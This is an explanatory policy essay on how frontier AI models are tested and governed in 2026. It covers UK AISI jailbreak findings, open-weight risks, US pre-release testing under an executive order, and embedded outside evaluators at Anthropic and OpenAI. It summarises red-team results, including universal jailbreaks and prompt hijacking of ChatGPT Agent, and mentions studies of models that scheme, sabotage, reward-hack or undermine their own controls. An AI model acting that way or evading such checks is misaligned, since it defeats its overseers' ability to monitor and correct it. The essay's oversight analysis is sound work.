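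UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by then. Progress was uneven, and some recent systems could still be jailbroken with basic, widely available techniques. Defences against biological misuse were among the strongest, partly because companies had built classifiers specifically for it. Jailbreaks for other kinds of request were often much easier to find. Differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack, so more capable models were not reliably safer. The institute concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences.

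In 2026, UK AISI tested the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, The Decoder reports. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

To test Astra's safeguards, OpenAI hired four private organisations and let them see which layer had blocked each attempt, which makes weaknesses easier to find. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which require a technique to unlock forbidden behaviour while leaving the model able to do the task well. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new techniques that got the model to help with exploits, and the company says it has added protections against them. One part of this work used about 200,000 hours of computing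 on advanced chips, not counting the attacking models.

Automation may also make expert hours a less useful measure. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search for jailbreaks, companies will need to report how much computing power an attack takes as well as how much human time.

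### Models that anyone can download

None of these layers is reliable for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The developer's classifiers and monitoring don't cover downloaded copies, just as they don't cover stolen ones, and UK AISI reports that users can cheaply remove the trained refusals with basic techniques. If someone finds a new weakness, the developer can't fix the copies people already have.

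Developers can instead try to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge by removing it from the training data. In October 2026, UK AISI found that this worked well for open-weight protein models and left their other abilities largely intact. But the protection may not last if someone trains the model further.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended releasing model weights in a July 2024 essay. He argued that open models should be safer because many more people can examine them, and that a model should be judged by whether it enables more harm than information anyone can quickly find online. That comparison has become less reassuring as models have improved. In a UK AISI study, non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who used only the internet.

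OpenAI gave a more specific defence when it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It had retrained the larger model as an attacker might, and reported that the model still did not reach OpenAI's High threshold for biology or cybersecurity. This is a better basis for releasing weights, because the test measures what the model could do if its safeguards failed. But such a test cannot justify releasing a model that has crossed the threshold, and it depends on the company's testers being as skilled as later attackers.

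Open-weight models also limit how long safeguards on other companies' models can keep a dangerous ability from attackers. UK AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time defenders have to prepare between learning of such an ability and attackers being able to use it. This buffer may be short for cyberattacks. In 2026, the institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

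## Government testing before release

American and British officials test many frontier models before release. In both countries the company decides whether to hand a model over, and the testing bodies have no power of their own to stop a launch. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to formalise the American testing. The officials finished a framework by August but have refused to publish it.

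### How a test works

The American tester is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which belongs to the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its British counterpart is UK AISI.

A test starts with an agreement between the government body and the company. CAISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. Meta was not included. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements that let officials examine a model before release, test it again afterwards and carry out joint research. NIST calls the improvements companies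 make as a result "voluntary".

When developers give CAISI access to a model, they often supply a version with safeguards reduced or removed, for the same reason that their own staff test helpful-only models. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Officials can therefore draw on secret knowledge of weapons that company staff lack.

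To check whether the safeguards work, testers need the version that customers will use, with every filter switched on. Companies often adjust those filters until shortly before launch, so testers may be examining a version that the company is about to replace.

NIST's announcement gives no minimum testing period, though the time available affects which questions testers can answer. Experts can sometimes find a universal jailbreak within hours, as experts at UK AISI did with GPT-5.5. A study of whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work could take much longer, because researchers have to recruit beginners and watch them attempt the work. If testers have only a week or two, they will mostly run automated tests and have experts attack the model.

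The company hears the results privately and decides what to do about them, while the public often learns much less. NIST reported in May that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, but it did not list the models or the findings. An outsider can therefore confirm that a company has an agreement with CAISI, but may have to rely on the company's system card to learn whether officials tested a particular model.

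UK AISI's testing is also voluntary. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues nevertheless consider the institute's role more firmly established than that of the US government under the new US framework. The institute publishes some of its findings, but its 2025 comparison of how long two leading systems resisted attack did not name the systems.

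### What some published tests found

In November 2024, the American and British institutes published a joint report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release the previous month. The American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks against the model's built-in safeguards and got past them in most cases. Anthropic released the model anyway, and the test does not seem to have delayed the launch. The decision is easier to defend because other models had the same weakness and Anthropic had not judged this one capable enough to need its stronger safeguards.

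OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and uses software on a person's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the model could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had studied the product before launch but attacked the released version, so customers were exposed until the fix.

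When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5, a configuration problem kept it from checking OpenAI's final repairs. Companies could avoid this by reserving the last few days of a testing period to retest the repaired system.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model prompted the US government to go further. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces Trump's executive order on AI to the company's announcement of the model in April 2026. Some officials had talked publicly of an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that must approve new drugs before anyone can sell them. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that both the May draft and the final order ruled out such a system.

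Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May but called off the signing, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead in AI (binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14. The version Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days and adds the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, to those the responsible agencies must consult. BGR identifies these as the two notable changes (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

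The table sets out the testing provisions, which are all in section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

| Provision | What the order provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber benchmarks | Agencies develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber abilities | How much developers learn, since agencies share assessments "as appropriate" |
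| "Covered frontier model" | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials | The threshold |
| Early access | Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to "other trusted partners" | Any minimum period, and how long the public must wait after the partners |
| Trusted partners | Developers and the government together select who gets early access, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure | The criteria for choosing them |
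| No licensing | Nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model | Whether officials may restrict a model under other laws |

Under the order, the 30 days run up to the model's release to trusted partners, such as banks or utilities that could use it to find flaws in their own systems. News reports often describe them as running up to public release, which may come later. The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that offered two days would still comply with the order.

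Only cyber abilities count towards the threshold. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI could still test it, because CAISI's agreements cover national security risks more broadly.

The NSA's role has attracted criticism because its director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the government could catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards independently. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers, though adding them may take more time than a 30-day window allows. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners.

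In the same order, Trump told agencies to strengthen their cyber defences, prosecute people who use AI to break into computers, and set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials coordinate fixes for software flaws. The White House launched the clearinghouse, called GOLD EAGLE, on 14 July.

### How voluntary the system was in its first weeks

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Access to both models stopped worldwide within ninety minutes, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit filed in a lawsuit over the government's secrecy. Officials had never before used this legal authority to control access to an AI model. Before lifting the controls, they let a limited group of trusted partners back onto Mythos 5.

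The clause against licensing bars anyone from reading section 3 as permission to create a licensing system. It did not prevent any of this because the Commerce Department was relying on export law rather than section 3.

The next case was OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the company announced on 26 June but released only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. It had told the government which partners were taking part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited release "bad news" and said the company had planned to open access to everyone that day. By 8 July the administration had agreed to a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

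The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the two episodes together "de facto licensing". It argues that a company that has just seen a competitor lose its product overnight can hardly refuse a government request. It acknowledges that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But it objects that one president's officials can decide who may sell a model, without a law from Congress, published criteria or a clear route to court.

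Less partisan readers also doubted that companies could easily stay out. Levi and colleagues note that the order contains no penalty for refusing, but think companies that refuse may be less likely to win government contracts or be chosen as trusted partners. Mondaq adds that they could face extra national security scrutiny.

### The framework that the government will not publish

On 3 August 2026 a White House official announced that the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Companies that were not invited did not learn what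 it contained. The framework is separate from the White House accord that six companies signed in September.

Readers can infer from the order that the framework covers confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk of insider leaks. They cannot tell what happens if a model does badly in testing, how quickly officials must reply to a company, or whether a company can challenge their decision.

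It is also unclear whether other governments can count as trusted partners. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the UK did not respond to its questions about this. If the American government gets a model first and Britain isn't a trusted partner, UK AISI might have to wait until the partners have the model, or even until the public does. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists sharing with foreign governments among the matters still unresolved in October.

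Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The government's first response was 132 pages from the White House science office. Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest.

On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to release the framework. They ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left, to Americans for Prosperity, a conservative free-market group. The signatories, listed with Americans for Responsible Innovation first (ARI, 2026), accepted that officials might have good reasons to withhold some parts, but argued that the government must still disclose the standards, requirements and structure of a process that could restrict public access to a model. They also warned that sharing the rules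 only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. Stan (2026) made the same complaint in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

The framework puts start-ups at a disadvantage. A large company that has read it can plan a launch around it and hire staff with security clearances, but a start-up may not find out that its model qualifies until officials call, when it may already have promised the model to customers.

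Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises a letter of 30 October in which the government explained why it withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. One was a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Officials wrote that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". They also cited a cybersecurity law, the privacy of presidential communications and legal advice, and the confidentiality of business information.

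Some of this secrecy is justified. If officials published the cyber benchmarks, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and hostile states would learn which abilities worry the NSA most. The list of trusted partners is also sensitive. According to the letter, officials derived it from confidential customer lists they had received for national security purposes. Attackers could also use it to decide whose accounts to steal to get access to the most capable hacking model available.

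The case for withholding the whole framework is much weaker. Protect Democracy has not asked for the benchmarks or the thresholds. It is hard to see how a hostile state would benefit from knowing how many days officials have to answer a company, or whether the company can appeal. In August, an unnamed official seemed to concede that the document was not classified, telling reporters that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the White House would share them with everyone. Yet in October the government withheld it partly under an exemption for material classified for national security reasons. Officials may have classified all or part of it in the meantime. By early November, no court had ruled on the government's reasons, and the government had not released the text.

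### Which models officials have reviewed

Forlini names four models as having gone through some form of government review: Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, GPT-5.6, and Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber. Google said on 21 July that it had shared 3.5 Flash Cyber with the government before release. All four models predate the finished framework. The government restricted the two Anthropic models only after their release, so they are poor examples of testing before release.

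Some evidence suggests that the system kept operating. The records that officials withheld in October include 28 messages to AI companies naming partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. The messages date from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch, to 17 September. Officials were therefore clearing partners before the framework existed and continued for at least six weeks after they finished it. The government's list of these records does not name the companies or models involved.

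### Whether testing matters without a veto

If government testers can only advise, a company can ignore their findings and release the model on schedule. It may still choose to act on the findings.

OpenAI had good reason to repair ChatGPT Agent quickly, because the flaws put its own customers at risk and the repair took a day. The company lacked information, which the testers supplied, so a power to block the release would have added little. Much government testing is probably useful in this way, especially if officials know things about weapons or hostile hackers that the company does not.

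A better test of the voluntary system would be a weakness that took two months to repair, found by officials when a competitor was about to launch. There is no well-documented public case of a company delaying a frontier model for that long purely because of what a government test found, though such cases may exist in private. CAISI has evaluated unreleased models, but NIST did not explain why they were unreleased, and they were most likely still in development.

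The launch of GPT-5.6 comes closest to a case of government test results changing a release. OpenAI changed the launch at the government's request, and most users waited about two weeks. But neither side published a test result that justified the delay, and the request came two weeks after the Commerce Department had shut off Anthropic's models. OpenAI may have agreed because it found the officials' concerns persuasive, because it feared the same treatment, or both. The episode is good evidence that a government with powers beyond testing can influence a release, but little evidence that test results alone can.

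The American system is thus formally voluntary, but officials can back it with export controls, which they have already used once. That probably makes companies take the testers more seriously. It may also lead them to focus on keeping officials happy, since they cannot point to a public standard they have met. Export controls are also blunt. When officials used them, every user lost access to two products over a bypass that Anthropic considered minor, so a government that wanted only a small change to a classifier might hesitate to use them.

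Several proposals would replace this informal power with a formal one. In October 2026 Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to make federal safety standards and independent testing mandatory (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress might let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, if officials disclose the decision and the company can challenge it in court. Under either approach, testers would need enough staff and time to judge models well, because a mistaken veto could keep a useful model from defenders as well as attackers.

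Officials could make the current system easier to judge without waiting for Congress. For each released model, CAISI could publish the dates it had access, the subjects it tested, and whether it had checked the company's fixes. This would show whether companies give testers enough time to find problems and see them fixed, without revealing any flaws or benchmarks.

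## Outside evaluators and auditors

Companies also invite private organisations to check their work, and in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let some of them work inside the company. These organisations call themselves evaluators, assessors or auditors, but the titles don't reliably show what they do. An outsider may test a model, review the company's reasoning about risks, or audit whether the company's controls work, and each job needs different access.

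### Testing a model

Outside testers try to find out what a model can do and how it behaves. Like government testers, private ones need early access, enough time and a version with fewer safeguards, and it helps if they can see the model's written reasoning. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous tasks, scheming, laboratory planning and hacking. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo, which specialises in models that deceive their developers, looked for strategic deception and sabotage, and compared Sol with other recent OpenAI models.

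A tester is independent if they can choose their own tests and publish unfavorable results. Who pays matters less, because other people can often repeat the tests once a model is public.

Testing a finished model can miss a lot, however. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about how well the company monitors its models. Apollo had an interest in arguing for embedded evaluators because it was preparing to become one, but the incidents of 2026 support its conclusion.

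### Reviewing a company's reasoning

A reviewer reads a company's case that its models are safe enough and judges whether the evidence supports it. The reviewer needs the unredacted report, the data behind it and staff who will answer questions. METR began doing this for Anthropic with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. METR also worked from an unredacted report when it reviewed the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026.

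METR (2026) next reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, relying partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR found that the survey provided little evidence either way because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly, it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

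METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's original report. The method Anthropic used to reach its conclusion could easily fail with a more capable model. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report.

Readers cannot repeat a review based on secret evidence, so they have to trust the reviewer. It therefore matters who picks the reviewer, since a company free to choose could look for a lenient one.

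### Auditing whether controls work

An auditor checks whether the safeguards a company describes work in practice. The auditor needs access to live systems, logs and staff, and sometimes permission to attack the controls. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR later helped identify gaps in OpenAI's monitoring.

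Auditors also need the freedom to examine things the company would rather they didn't see. If the company chooses which systems they examine, they may report accurately on the best-protected ones and never learn about the rest.

In early 2026, METR tried a broader assessment that covered companies' practices as well as their models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk that AI agents working inside the companies would act against their developers' intentions.

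Calling any of this an "audit" may suggest more certainty than anyone can yet provide. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with established accounting rules. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

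### Money and personal ties

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Some evaluators refuse payment. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is taking no money from OpenAI for its current work there, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace.

In August 2026, the evaluator METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments. AI companies have also given it access to their models and tokens to run them. Funding from other sources makes an evaluator less dependent on these companies, but METR could not do much of its work if the companies withdrew access to their models.

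Personal ties are harder to avoid in such a small field. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic to act as a check on it. He quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers who are related to its staff, live with them or are romantically involved with them, but does not cover friendships or shared offices.

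### External review under Anthropic's policy

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to "work toward" regular public review of its risk reports. The policy requires a full review only if a report both covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its AI-research threshold and is so heavily redacted that readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with it.

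The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can declare a report significantly redacted, request a public or private review of any report, and approve or reject the reviewers. These powers make it harder for Anthropic's executives to avoid scrutiny or pick a friendly reviewer.

In a full review, the reviewers see everything except what Anthropic has to withhold for legal reasons. They judge the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions, including whether any hidden material matters to a disagreement. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have usually approved the report before the reviewers start work. Anthropic says it will try to have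 reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report.

The first condition is a weakness because Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and a reviewer might dispute that decision. The publication rules may also not cover reviews that Anthropic commissions voluntarily. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report for METR, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication and redact any part of it. Anthropic used neither right, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But readers of a favourable review should still check whether the company could have suppressed an unfavourable one.

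Anthropic also promises to have an outside reviewer check, about once a year, whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published every report on time without learning whether its safeguards work.

### METR's team inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun with a team from METR. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and work in its offices. Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require some redactions. SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture also evaluate Anthropic, with less access and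 more limited rights to publish.

On 5 November, METR published two documents based on its closer access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The review also let outsiders compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was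 consistent with that figure but gave readers little idea of how close the estimate was to two. This matters because Anthropic's AI-research threshold depends partly on whether progress has doubled.

The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much a company can withhold even without a veto. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, since publishing the details could speed up the race that worries METR. But readers then have to take much of METR's judgement on trust, as they previously had to take Anthropic's. METR reduced this problem by listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

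Gyges' main objection is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR works by invitation, without the legal powers of a bank supervisor. The November documents show that METR will publish findings awkward for Anthropic, but they don't show what would happen if METR told the company to stop training a model.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. Later that month the company published seven principles for outside assessors, including that it should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use, but harder to justify for a finding that the company's safety argument is weak, because publishing that would not help an attacker.

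On 16 November, the company named four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They have quite different tasks:

- Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. It will check whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.
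- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that the company's tests and monitors missed. It has also provisionally agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring again.
- Transluce is reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

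Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than to outside scrutiny, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the extra help but compares it to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

The table compares the terms at both companies.

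| Arrangement | Access | Redaction | Delay or veto | Published or planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full external review under Anthropic's policy | Whole risk report, apart from legally required redactions | Reviewers must protect confidential information | No veto; Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days | METR has published at least five reviews since October 2025, some on other terms |
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic can redact non-public information; METR can say so, and say whether its findings depended on it | No veto | Two documents on automated research, November 2026 |
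| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request a delay | Two reports planned |
| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | OpenAI can redact confidential information | OpenAI can request a delay | Two assessments planned; October report on monitoring came from earlier work |
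| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | OpenAI can request it for non-public information | OpenAI can request a delay and bars results on internal-only models | One report planned |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal workings of models in training | OpenAI can redact confidential information | OpenAI can request a delay | Findings to appear as the work proceeds |

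Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they can see more than the parties first agreed. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can also take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive Transluce's findings unredacted.

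Transluce cannot publish results about models used only inside the company, which is a serious limitation. An unreleased research model did most of the hacking in July. If Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model now, it could tell the board committee but could not publish the result.

Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo can publish what employees tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo would need to find this in the logs or get OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such conditions publicly an essential part of the agreement.

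Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, which might reveal problems they had not thought to ask about. If an employee who is not on the pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could easily discourage someone with a complaint.

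OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. A limited pilot is a reasonable way to start, and no law required OpenAI to run one. But Mowshowitz is right that the pilot falls short of what Altman promised in September.

### The White House accord

The six companies that signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 all promised outside assessment. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft signed the White House commitments of 2023 but not this accord.

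As Mascellino reports, the accord says that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
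- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor and ensures that the company acts on them.

The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December, the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company has until 31 December 2026 to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

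The accord sets no penalty for a company that misses these dates. Trump called it "morally binding". He also said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

The audit has no set standard either. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but for now each can decide with its auditor what to examine. The wording "auditor or evaluator" could cover very different work. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of keeping the accord. METR's proposed assessment of OpenAI's monitoring would closely match the third layer, because it would examine whether a control works. Goodfire's debugging would not, although Goodfire is an outside organisation with deep access.

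The companies also have no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and receive the report years later, and none of the agreed deadlines requires it to publish the report. In January, outsiders will be able to check whether each company has announced a roadmap and named an auditor, but it will be much harder to tell whether its minimum standards exist or are any good. The board meeting is only an aim, so missing it would not clearly break a promise.

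### The case for and against self-regulation

Trump presented the accord as proof that the industry can govern itself and praised its "tremendous self-policing" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, offered more cautious support in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calling the companies' voluntary approach a positive step in many ways but one that left questions unanswered.

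One advantage of self-regulation is speed. METR's team was inside Anthropic about a month after Amodei's pledge and published its first findings three weeks later. Another advantage is room to experiment. If evaluators do not yet know how to measure the risk that a model will escape control, a detailed legal standard written now could commit everyone to poor tests.

The main argument against self-regulation is that companies can narrow or withdraw what they have offered. OpenAI did not need anyone's permission to provide less access than Altman had promised. Self-regulation also does nothing about a company that refuses to take part or hires the least demanding auditor it can find. The public seems sceptical too. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken shortly before the signing, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

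Some of the companies' own statements support this criticism. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". Anthropic's policy says the best approach is probably for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

Uncertainty about evaluation methods is a good reason not to write detailed tests into law, but it does little to justify letting companies decide whether evaluators get access. A law could guarantee evaluators access and the right to publish their conclusions, while leaving them free to improve their methods. Evaluators would then not have to worry about losing access over a damaging finding.

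## Deciding to release, restrict or delay a model

Outside assessors can publish what they find, but the company decides whether to launch. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive makes the final decision, alone or with one colleague, and relies mostly on papers written by the company's own staff. In 2026 both companies faced this decision with models that had unusually strong hacking abilities. OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model in August and released it on 3 September. Anthropic has sold each of its recent top models in two forms, Fable and Mythos.

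### Who decides, and on what papers

OpenAI bases its decision on two documents. The Safety Advisory Group uses the Capabilities Report to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff prepare a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose other terms. OpenAI wants these proposals to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which may encourage the group to attach conditions to a release it might otherwise oppose.

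OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may overrule the group. He can also decide without consulting it, because OpenAI's policy is that the group cannot "filibuster". The company's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and choose its chair, who settles its disagreements. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. But the framework doesn't require the board to approve a release beforehand, so customers may already have the model when the board objects.

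At Anthropic, staff experts draft the risk report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans. The officer is also responsible for approving decisions to develop or release particular models. On paper, the officer has more power than OpenAI's advisory group, because the chief executive needs the officer's approval. But the officer is an employee, and the policy has no procedure for settling a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive.

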